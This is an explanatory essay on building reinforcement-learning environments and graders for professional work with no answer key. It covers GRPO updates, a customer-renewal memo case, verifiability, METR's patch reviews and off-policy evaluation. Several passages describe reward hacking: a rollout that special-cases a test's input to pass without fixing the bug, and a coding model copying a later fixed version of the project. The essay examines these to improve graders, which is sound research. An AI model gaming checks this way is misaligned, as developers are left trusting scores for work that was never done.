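# Designing reinforcement learning environments for professional work that is hard to grade automatically

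## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and what does its grader do?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Its current wave in language models began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. Developers have since applied the method to office work, first to routine tasks such as filling in spreadsheets and updating customer records, and then to analysis and advice. Much of that work has no answer key. The quality of advice depends on circumstances that the instructions may not mention, but training still requires a score. Designing an environment for such work means building the setting in which the model acts and a way to score its attempts, which is usually harder.

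Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is, in effect, a rule for choosing what to do next. The environment is everything the policy acts on (files, software, tools, sometimes simulated people), together with the rules that determine what each action changes. A task adds an instruction, a starting state and a grader to the environment. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the grader scores it. The grader can be a program, a language model, a person or a combination of these.

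*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Barber and Denain, Epoch AI, January 2026) describes a typical coding task. The task starts from a snapshot of a software project that has a bug and a set of failing tests. The environment supplies an operating system and tools for working on the code, and the instruction is to fix the bug. In a rollout, the model might open a dozen files, change four lines, run the program, change one line back and stop. The grader then runs the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this kind, includes tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass, so a repair that breaks something else earns no credit.

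In one office task, the model is given a working copy of Excel, a raw table and an instruction to build a pivot table showing revenue by region. It uses the program much as a clerk would, and the grader compares the finished sheet with a correct version.

That copy of Excel can host hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up another project takes little work. Perhaps for this reason, people in the field use "environment" and "task" loosely. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) counts the tasks, tools and grader as parts of the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey that draws on more than 2,000 publications, separates the environment from the task. It defines the environment, which determines what the model can do, as ⟨S, A, P⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of available actions, and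 P is a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the model acts. It defines the task, which sets what the model should do, as ⟨R, ρ₀, γ, H⟩, where R is a reward function, ρ₀ is a distribution over starting states, γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and H is the horizon at which the attempt ends. The distinction is useful because either part can be bad while the other is good. For example, a perfect replica of a sales department's software is of little use if the grader rewards the wrong advice.

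### One update, step by step

A verifiable reward is a score that comes from a fixed check. For mathematics, the check can be simple. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), for example, used a reward of 1 if a response contained the correct final answer and 0 if it did not.

A score of 1 means little on its own, though, because nearly every attempt at an easy problem earns it. Training therefore compares each score with a baseline, which is roughly the score to expect on that task. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*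 (2025) points out that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than older methods needed, because each attempt is judged against the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per task.

Four are enough to see the arithmetic. The policy makes four attempts at the bug, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The grader runs the tests. The first and fourth attempts pass and the other two fail, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each score gives the advantages:

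Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r), which here yields +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5.

The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the first and fourth rollouts more probable and that of the second and third less probable, in proportion to each rollout's advantage. In the basic version, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout carries the same advantage, so the trainer reinforces a pointless detour in a successful repair as much as the edit that made the repair. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which requires a grader that can judge steps.

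Now suppose the second rollout added a special case for the one input the test uses, without repairing anything. The test would pass, the grader would give the rollout a 1, and the mean would rise to 0.75.

| Rollout | Bug fixed? | Score from a sound grader | Advantage | Score from the faulty grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
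| 3 | no | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |

The bogus repair now has the same advantage as the two real ones, so the trainer reinforces it just as strongly. The scores are the trainer's only measure of quality. The error also affects the rollouts that the grader scored correctly. The trainer now reinforces the real repairs half as strongly as before and discourages the plain failure 50% more strongly.

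A result that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for right-or-wrong scores makes the damage easier to see. Take, for each rollout, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that rollout more likely. One GRPO update then equals

σ × (average direction of the credited rollouts − average direction of the others),

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, or √(k(G − k))/G when the grader credits k rollouts out of G. In the example σ goes from 0.50 to 0.43 when the grader errs. So the multiplier barely shrinks, and what changes is the direction, which now leads partly towards the bogus repair. Nothing in the size of the update would alert anyone.

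That formula belongs to the original form of GRPO, which divides each advantage by σ after subtracting the mean. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. The table follows this variant. The difference matters a good deal when a grader gives marks between 0 and 1, as graders of office work often do. Suppose that four memos are equally good and a language model acting as grader marks them 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.005, which is close to zero. With it, they are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as the original method produces for two correct repairs and two failures, so noise in the grading affects training as much as a real difference in quality would.

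If all the scores in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from it. Whether four attempts all pass or all fail, each score equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, Bay and Yearick give the chance of such a group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, they put the overall share of such groups at 44%. The computing spent on these groups doesn't improve the model, so task builders aim for a difficulty at which some attempts succeed and some fail. In office work, the same waste can occur even at the right difficulty if the grader is too coarse to tell a good memo from a mediocre one.

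Another advantage of fixed checks is that they stay as reliable when the style of the model being trained changes, while a model that grades memos may get worse. A trained grader's scores are reliable only on outputs that resemble the ones it learned from, so trainers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting far from its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty because a rule for checking sums works equally well on any output. A fixed check can still be wrong, as the test with the special case was.

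### From code to the office

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people, nine in calls and nine in writing, who work at companies that build environments, at leading AI developers or at newer laboratories. According to these people, environments for mathematics and coding came first and remain the most common. Coding environments are still in heavy demand, but mathematics may now be shrinking, partly because skill at it carries over less well to other work. They saw the most notable growth in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or making slides from a brief.

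Multiple interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. One founder had heard of $20,000 but thought it rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The settings for tasks are priced separately, at about $20,000 for a replica of an ordinary website and around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complicated as the messaging program Slack. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses around $2,400 of computing per task, so a bad task can waste more money in computing than it cost to buy.

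The most consistent worry was reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the work. For example, a coding model may look up later versions of the project, where the bug is already fixed. One founder said that making a grader robust against this takes "many many iterations". A close second was maintaining quality while producing tasks in bulk. Managing experts and checking their work was a bigger problem there than finding them.

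Eighteen mostly anonymous people are a small sample, and several of them sell the environments whose growth they predicted. The price range is more reliable than the forecasts, because a researcher on the buying side confirmed what the founders said. Later reports also suggest growth. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a product head at the data company Scale AI as saying that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Investors have put $40 million into Bespoke Labs, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026), and $16 million into Plato, which builds simulated workplaces, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which relays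 an article in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer for which the data company Turing invented employees with salaries and private lives. Another simulation is a wrongful-death suit against a care home, with more than 100 fictional documents.

One founder explained the boom in office tasks by saying that AI labs look for work that is valuable and quantifiable. An expense report is both, because someone can check whether the right figures are in the right fields. A lawyer's advice on whether to settle a lawsuit is also valuable, but nobody can check it that way.

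### A customer who threatens to leave

The same difficulty arises in an invented case much smaller than a lawsuit. A customer pays a company $200,000 a year. The contract is about to expire, and the customer has written to say that it will probably go elsewhere. The account manager must advise what to offer. The company's records show that it offered a 10% discount and the customer renewed at $180,000.

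Turning this into a training task is routine except for the grader. The environment contains the emails, the contract, the customer database and the customer's product usage figures. The starting state is the morning the threat arrived, with everything later removed. The instruction is to write a memo recommending an offer. There are four families of grader to choose from.

A fixed check tests something with a definite right answer, such as whether the memo states the current price correctly or keeps the discount within the manager's authority. In a comparison with a reference, the grader measures the memo against one that an expert wrote, or against what the company did. With a rubric, the grader marks the memo against a list of weighted criteria written for the task, such as whether it identifies why the customer is unhappy. In a comparison between outputs, the grader decides which of two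 or more memos is best, without using an absolute standard.

Lee advises using a fixed check wherever a true answer exists, because it is faster, cheaper and more consistent, and using judges, checklists and comparisons only where none does. In the renewal case, fixed checks cover only peripheral parts of the memo. Suppose the grader treats the record as the true answer for the recommendation, and four rollouts recommend, in turn, the 10% discount in the record, a 25% discount, no discount but a quick repair of the fault the customer complained about, and a telephone call before any offer. The grader returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The advantages are +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the trainer makes the model more likely to recommend the 10% discount and less likely to recommend the telephone call, whether or not the call would have kept the customer at the full price.

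## Why does some professional work resist automatic grading?

The telephone call may have been the best of those four recommendations, but the instruction and the record don't contain enough information to tell, and some of what is missing isn't in any file. The renewal memo is hard to grade for five reasons. First, the right answer depends on circumstances outside the instruction. Second, experienced people apply part of the standard without being able to state it. Third, the qualities of a good offer conflict with each other. Fourth, competent people weigh those qualities differently. Fifth, the events that would show who was right come late or never. Each problem needs a different remedy, and some have only a partial one.

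### Five causes in one memo

Suppose the customer is a hospital, and the sales team plans to use its name in a bid for a much larger hospital chain. A 25% discount might then be cheap. But if forty other customers have contracts entitling them to the lowest price the company gives anyone, even the 10% discount could cost more than the customer is worth. The instruction and the customer's email are the same in both cases. Some companies also never put a discount in writing before someone has spoken to the customer, and their managers would mark down a memo that recommended doing so. *Veritas* (2026), which deals with generating graders for tasks that lack them, gives a smaller example. An agent handling a refund must obtain confirmation before paying and send a report afterwards, but these duties appear only in the company's policy, not in the task text. A grader based on the text alone would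 give full marks to an agent that skipped both.

An experienced account manager might read the customer's email and decide that the threat is a bluff. She could point to a phrase or to the timing as evidence, but she probably couldn't give a rule that would work on the next email. Brown (2026) similarly observes in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* that people can often look at what an AI agent did and say whether it was good, but that writing the rule down beforehand is harder. One of his examples is handling a refund well. Fixed checks also depend partly on tacit judgment. Keles, who writes about software verification, points out that a machine checks only the facts that a person chose to test, and doubts that two people would choose the same tests for the same system.

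The conflict between qualities appears when the manager calculates expected revenue. Suppose she estimates an 80% chance of renewal with a 10% discount and a 95% chance with a 25% discount. Expected revenue for the year is 0.80 × $180,000 = $144,000 with the smaller discount and 0.95 × $150,000 = $142,500 with the larger. That difference is too small to settle the choice, which depends more on how badly the company wants to avoid losing a customer and how much it minds starting next year's negotiation from a lower price. A grader has to combine all this into one number, so somebody has to decide how to weigh each consideration, and a company that is short of cash will weigh them differently from one that is about to be sold.

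Two good sales directors could agree on every fact in a customer's file, yet one might recommend calling the customer and the other sending a discount. Neither would have made a mistake that the other could point out. Researchers can measure how often experts agree, but that doesn't tell them which expert to follow when they disagree.

Waiting for the outcome would settle the argument slowly and only in part. The company finds out after some weeks whether the customer has signed, and after a year or more whether the customer will stay. It never finds out what the telephone call would have led to, because nobody made it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives graver examples of late consequences, including thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Training can't wait a year for each score, so the grader has to mark the memo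 on the day, when good advice and merely plausible advice can look the same.

### Hard to grade, hard to do and badly specified

Even so, a junior employee or a language model could write the memo in an afternoon. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of doing various tasks with the effort of checking them. A Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

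Checking work can also require the same knowledge as doing it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), language models verified answers to many kinds of problem. On Sudoku, logic puzzles, and school and competition mathematics, they verified answers better than their success at solving the problems would suggest. On other tasks, verifying an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it. The renewal memo is probably similar to these, since a model that doesn't know how customers behave when contracts expire can't tell whether the memo's advice is good.

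The same split exists in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, concludes that how well AI systems do a task depends more on whether the result can be verified than on how difficult the task is. Current systems do well when they can run a test suite or reproduce a crash. There is less evidence that they succeed at work such as writing accurate documentation or matching a designer's intent, where faulty output can look acceptable and checking it properly takes a lot of effort.

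A badly specified task can easily look like one that needs judgement to grade. *Veritas* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Those tests were too narrow, but someone could have rewritten them. In the renewal case, if the instruction doesn't ask for a percentage but the grader requires one, a memo that gives the right offer in dollars would fail. Adding a sentence to the instruction would fix that. Bad specification is the problem if competent people would give the same marks once they had the missing sentence, but not if they would still differ.

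### Does ease of checking decide what AI learns?

Wei draws a bold conclusion from his examples. He claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that a task meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
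- the score tracks quality closely;
- the score can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The renewal memo does not meet the condition about agreement. A model judge could quickly score and rank thousands of memos, but its scores might be a poor measure of their quality.

Wei later calls the claim a rule instead of a law in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, and adds that it doesn't predict how long AI would take to solve a problem. Karpathy makes nearly the same claim in *Verifiability*, but in terms of practice. A model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. He expects other tasks to lag, including strategic ones and those that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense. On those tasks, models have to improve through imitation or by generalising from what they have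 practised.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have since solved them. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore comes from a selected group of tasks, and progress on the remaining tasks could go unrecorded. One of his older posts contains a counterexample, where he says that language models got good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good evaluations for them.

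*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) tests this more broadly by comparing 22 domains and 55 closed loops, in which AI systems improve by using feedback on their own results. It finds that the loops track the kind of verification available rather than how capable models already are. In law, economics, clinical decision support, history and philosophy, models have capability scores between 67.8 and 80.8, comparable to those in domains where such loops have worked, but practice in these five fields has no automatic target. This gives Wei some support, though the finding is partly true by construction, because nobody can close a loop without some check. The capability scores also come from tests of recall, and in every domain models score 35 to 83 points lower on practice, so they may know a good deal of law and still be poor at practising it.

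In April 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the new model. Part of that rise may come from changes to the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June. Even so, Wei would predict fast progress on hard but checkable problems.

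GPT-5.5 also did well at office work, though. On GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals, it won or tied 84.9% of the time. That figure can't be compared with the 35.4%, because the two measure different things, but it does show that models can get good at work that has no answer key. It doesn't show how they got good, and the skill may have carried over from checkable tasks. Wei's claim is a good guide to where reinforcement learning with fixed checks will work quickly, but it is too strong as a law about everything AI can learn, and nothing measured in these comparisons justifies the word "proportional".

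### Rating 17,951 tasks

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimate how much of the economy suits this kind of training. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from a US database and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate them. The model first decided whether a task needs a body. If so, the task scored 0, as 43.9% of the scored tasks did. It then rated the others from 1 (infeasible) to 10 (ideal) on eight dimensions. These are the average ratings for the 10,045 tasks that got that far:

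| Dimension | What earns the lowest rating | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Task variability | Every instance is unique | 4.4 |
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | 5.2 |
| Sequential decisions | Dozens of decisions, each depending on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Simulability | The task needs live markets or real people with something at stake | 5.6 |
| Observability | Critical information is tacit | 5.8 |
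| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complicated proprietary software with no scripting | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | No finished product to inspect | 6.6 |

The RL Feasibility Index for a task is

RL = (S̄ − 1)/9 × 100,

where S̄ is the mean of the eight ratings. Straight ones give 0 and straight tens give 100. If the renewal memo earned 3, 3, 5, 4, 4, 3, 8 and 8, in the order of the table, S̄ would be 4.75 and the index about 42. The average for tasks that don't need a body is 52. The memo would gain a good deal from being a document that a model can write with ordinary tools, though neither fact helps anyone judge the advice.

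Averaging the ratings can hide a very low one. A task rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, which is higher than the 76.1 for data entry keyers, the top occupation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not verified. That argument seems to support using the lowest rating as the score instead. In practice the distortion is limited, because most of the ratings tend to rise and fall together.

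The researchers score each occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks, weighted by importance. Feasibility is highest for mid-level positions, at 42.9, compared with 37.0 for entry-level positions and 34.2 for executives. Physical work probably lowers the scores of junior jobs. For executives, the researchers point to subjective criteria for success and settings that are hard to simulate. For example, drafting correspondence gets different ratings for a legal secretary, whose letters are routine and follow templates, and a chief executive, whose letters may be strategic and high-stakes. Because the researchers told the model to take the occupation into account, this example illustrates their reasoning and is not an independent finding.

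The larger limitation is that language models made the ratings, and nobody tested those ratings by training a model on the tasks. Two other models ranked occupations very similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, but models can make the same mistake. The instructions also required raters to count methods that might plausibly arrive within five years, and described reinforcement learning as feasible for subjective tasks that can be broken down into verifiable criteria. Whether work like the renewal memo can be broken down this way is in dispute, so the average of 5.2 for verification may overstate how easily work can be verified.

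### Patches that pass the tests

Software has unusually good fixed checks, but they still miss much of what programmers want. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared tests with human review.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed all the tests written by the original programmers. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed code changes) and found that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on the whole task. The sample of four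 passing patches is very small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is stronger evidence. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of those. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

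The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. But if the reward comes only from the tests, a passing patch that maintainers would reject gets the same reward as one they would merge. The two differ partly in how well they follow the project's own conventions, which the tests don't cover.

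The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, even though every one had previously been approved for merging. Some of the rejections may have other causes, since the reviewers worked on old problems and without their usual automated checks. METR nonetheless sees some subjectivity in judging the final work needed before a merge. The maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being fit to merge, so they disagreed more about whether the work was finished than about whether it was sound.

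### Would more context settle it?

One objection is that all these difficulties come from not writing enough down, and that a grader could mark the memo if the task included the other customers' contracts, the house rules and the director's priorities. *CAPE* (2025) defends a version of this view, arguing that properties that seem subjective can be checked objectively once the context is fixed. It cites work by Su and colleagues in which different models agreed closely on whether answers in medicine, chemistry and economics were right when they had an expert's answer to compare with. But that agreement shows only that models can match an answer to a reference. If the reference in the renewal case were the company's 10% discount, several judges could all mark down the telephone call.

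The objection is right when the problem is missing information about the circumstances. The hospital bid, the lowest-price clauses and the rule about speaking to the customer first can all go into files. It is partly right about tacit knowledge, because patient questioning will draw out some of the account manager's reasons. Written guidance also helps when qualities conflict. For example, a director can write that keeping the customer matters more than this year's revenue. But to settle every close case in advance, she would have to be so specific that she had already made each decision herself.

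Disagreement between experts is harder to resolve because it can persist even when they have all the relevant context. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates the uncertainty that more context would remove, δᵣ, from the uncertainty that would remain, δᵤ. It proves that if δᵤ is above zero, no check that always gives the same verdict on the same output can be perfectly accurate. For example, if five directors read the same complete file, and three approve of the telephone call while two do not, any fixed verdict on the call contradicts at least two of them. The company can choose one director's view as the standard. This gives the grader a definite standard, and the model learns that director's preferences. One company may want that, but it is a poor basis for a model that thousands of companies will use.

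More context cannot supply the missing outcome either, because on the morning of the threat nobody knew how the customer would respond to a call. The files could show how similar customers had responded, and a grader could reward a memo for using that evidence well. But the grade would then measure the memo's reasoning, and a well-reasoned recommendation can still lose the customer.

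## What can be learned when only the path taken was observed?

In the renewal example, the company offered a 10% discount and the customer renewed at $180,000. A 5% offer might have earned $190,000, or it might have lost the customer. Training requires a ranking of the two offers, but the company's records are consistent with either ranking because they contain only the outcome of the 10% offer.

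Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Let Y(a) be what the company would earn from this customer if it made offer a. Then Y(10%) is $180,000, while Y(5%), Y(25%) and the value of the telephone call are counterfactual outcomes, which nobody observed. The benefit of offering 10% instead of 5% is Y(10%) − Y(5%), but the company can never observe both terms.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between questions about seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how often customers who received a 5% offer renewed. A question about doing is how often customers like this one would renew if the company offered them 5%. A question about imagining is whether this particular customer, having accepted 10%, would also have accepted 5%. Training doesn't require answers to questions about imagining. A policy can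 use only what is in the customer's file, so the best it can do is make the offer that earns the most on average from customers with similar files. In symbols, it should maximise V(π) = E[Y(A)], the expected earnings when the policy π chooses the offer A. Estimating V(π) means answering a question about doing, which is possible from records only under conditions that professional work often fails to meet.

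### Reweighting old decisions

The usual way to evaluate a new policy from old records is importance weighting. It counts a past case more heavily if the new policy would be likelier than the old one to make the same choice:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ × π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the file in case i, Aᵢ is the offer the manager made, and Yᵢ is what the company earned. The probability of making that offer on that file is π₀ for the old managers and π for the new policy.

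Suppose past managers offered a 5% discount in one case in a hundred, regardless of what was in the file, and the new policy always offers it. Each 5% case then gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and every other case gets zero. Among 1,000 past renewals, ten customers received a 5% offer. If seven of them renewed at $190,000, the estimate for the new policy is 7 × 100 × $190,000 / 1,000 = $133,000 per customer, which is less than the $144,000 the account manager expected from a 10% discount. If one more customer had renewed, the estimate would be $152,000, and the 5% offer would rank above the 10% discount instead of below it.

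If no manager ever offered 5%, every case gets a weight of zero and there is no estimate. Importance weighting therefore needs overlap, meaning that the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that where overlap fails completely, the data contain no information about rewards. Analysts can trim cases with extreme weights to make the estimate more stable, but the estimate then usually applies to a different group of customers.

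Another option is to fit a model that predicts earnings from the file and the offer, then use it to predict earnings for an offer of 5%. A line fitted to past offers of 10%, 15% and 20% will give a prediction, but customers might take a very small discount as an insult, and the data would not show that. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns generally that such extrapolation goes wrong when the model has the wrong form, and that the danger grows with the number of possible actions.

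### Why written work has almost no overlap

There are vastly more possible memos than possible discounts, which number a few dozen. Even if a writer had only two equally likely choices for each word, a particular 300-word memo would have a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Past managers almost certainly never wrote the memo that the new policy would write, and nobody knows how likely they were to write the memos they did. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) finds that most existing estimators degrade severely when there are many actions, which rules them out for many uses, including language models.

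Records of automated systems can be even harder to learn from. Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 post by Stefan Riezler, explains that commercial translation systems show each user only the output the system rates best, to avoid showing people inferior translations. The policy that produced the records therefore gave every alternative a probability of zero. The post cites proofs that learning from such records is impossible in general, though it also describes methods that work in some cases by accepting a biased estimate.

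One way round the problem is to compare broad approaches instead of exact texts. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) sort past texts into a small number of codes. In the renewal case these might be "discount", "repair the fault" and "call first". Their method, PolicyLift, looks for codes that predict the outcome and occur across many kinds of case. It then learns which code works best in each situation, considering only codes that the old system used reasonably often there. To produce a text, it draws drafts from the old system until one has the chosen code. If one in a hundred of those drafts recommends calling first, finding one takes a hundred drafts on average.

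On a benchmark of personalised texts built on film ratings, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. On a headline-writing task it gained 0.048, but assigning the codes at random gained 0.040, and the error ranges overlap, so the learned codes may have contributed little. Both tests used simulated rewards instead of live readers. The method can't find an approach that the old system never took, or choose the better of two memos that both recommend a call. Its guarantee holds only if the records contain everything that influenced both the old choices and the outcomes, which is rarely true of records of experts' work.

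### What the manager knew and the file doesn't show

An account manager who can hear that a customer is bluffing will save the discount for customers who mean it. Suppose that 100 customers are bluffing and 100 are serious. Bluffers renew 90% of the time with or without a discount, while serious customers renew 50% of the time with one and 20% without. The managers judge most of them correctly, so the records look like this:

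| | Offered a discount | Offered none |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing customers who renewed | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| Serious customers who renewed | 45 of 90 | 2 of 10 |
| All customers who renewed | 54 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

If the file doesn't say who was bluffing, only the last row is visible, and a model trained on it would learn that discounts drive customers away. In fact, discounts helped considerably with serious customers and made no difference to the others. This is called confounding, where something outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. Importance weighting doesn't remove it, because the weights correct only for differences that are in the file. The formal condition, called ignorability, is that among cases with the same file, the choice of action is unrelated to how each action would turn out. Skilled professionals break this condition because they base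 their choices partly on relevant information that the file doesn't record.

In some work the decision also determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this in 2017 as the selective-labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one wants to improve. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of a crime among released defendants with given recorded facts, when the court wants P(Y | X), the chance among all defendants with those facts. *Man and machine* (2026) explains that giving each jailed defendant the crime rate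 of released defendants with the same recorded facts fails if judges also act on unrecorded information, because the two groups then differ even when their recorded facts match.

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Some courts assign judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, but we observe more outcomes for the lenient judges because they release more people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method called contraction. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose more of them to jail, until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. They then compared crime rates and found that the algorithm did better than some judges. A company could use the same method if it assigned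 customers to managers by rota and some managers gave discounts much more freely than others. The method can't show what would happen if a court released defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, or if the company made an offer that none of its managers would make.

### Rewarding luck

Even when an outcome is visible, it is a poor way to grade a single decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and monetary gambles to people and told them how each had turned out. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information that had been available to the decision-maker. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked agreed that results shouldn't count.

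A grader that uses raw outcomes has the same bias by design. If a 10% offer has an 80% chance of success, one sound recommendation in five will score zero. This averages out over thousands of customers, and the better offer scores higher, but it doesn't average out within one training task. The policy may attempt the same file 64 times, and if that customer happened to leave, every attempt that recommends the 10% offer scores zero. More attempts on the file would only repeat that chance outcome, so the remedy has to be more files.

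### Replaying a world that doesn't react

The missing outcomes can sometimes be computed. In *Causality in Real-World RL*, Madeka describes a shop that buys a product at $1 and sells it at $2. It starts with 100 units, and customers want 20, then 20, then 60. Between those periods the shop ordered 10 units and then 50. It took $200 in sales, paid $60 for stock and had 60 units left. Suppose it had instead ordered nothing and then 10. If its orders don't affect how much customers want, the demand figures still hold, so it would have sold the same 100 units, paid $10 and had 10 left. The same three demand figures can be used to score any other pair of orders.

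Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, built a training environment for Amazon on this principle. They divided the situation into things that the buyer's orders don't influence, such as demand, prices and delivery times, and the stock level, which follows from the orders by arithmetic. Their theory shows how much this helps. If rewards in each period lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the replayed value of every one of K policies is within

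T × √(log(K/δ) / N)

of its true value, where T is the number of periods and N the number of recorded histories. K appears only inside a logarithm. With 80,000 histories and δ = 0.05, going from a thousand candidate policies to a million raises the margin from about 1.1% to 1.4% of the largest possible total. The result assumes that the histories are independent, which is generous for products that share a Christmas season.

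Sales records understate demand when a product is out of stock, so Madeka and colleagues first estimated the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. If 5% of visitors normally buy and 400 people visited while the product was out of stock, the estimate adds 20 units to demand. The researchers then tested the trained policy on 10,000 real products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning each product to the new policy or the existing one. Products under the new policy had about 12% less stock, with no statistically detectable change in revenue.

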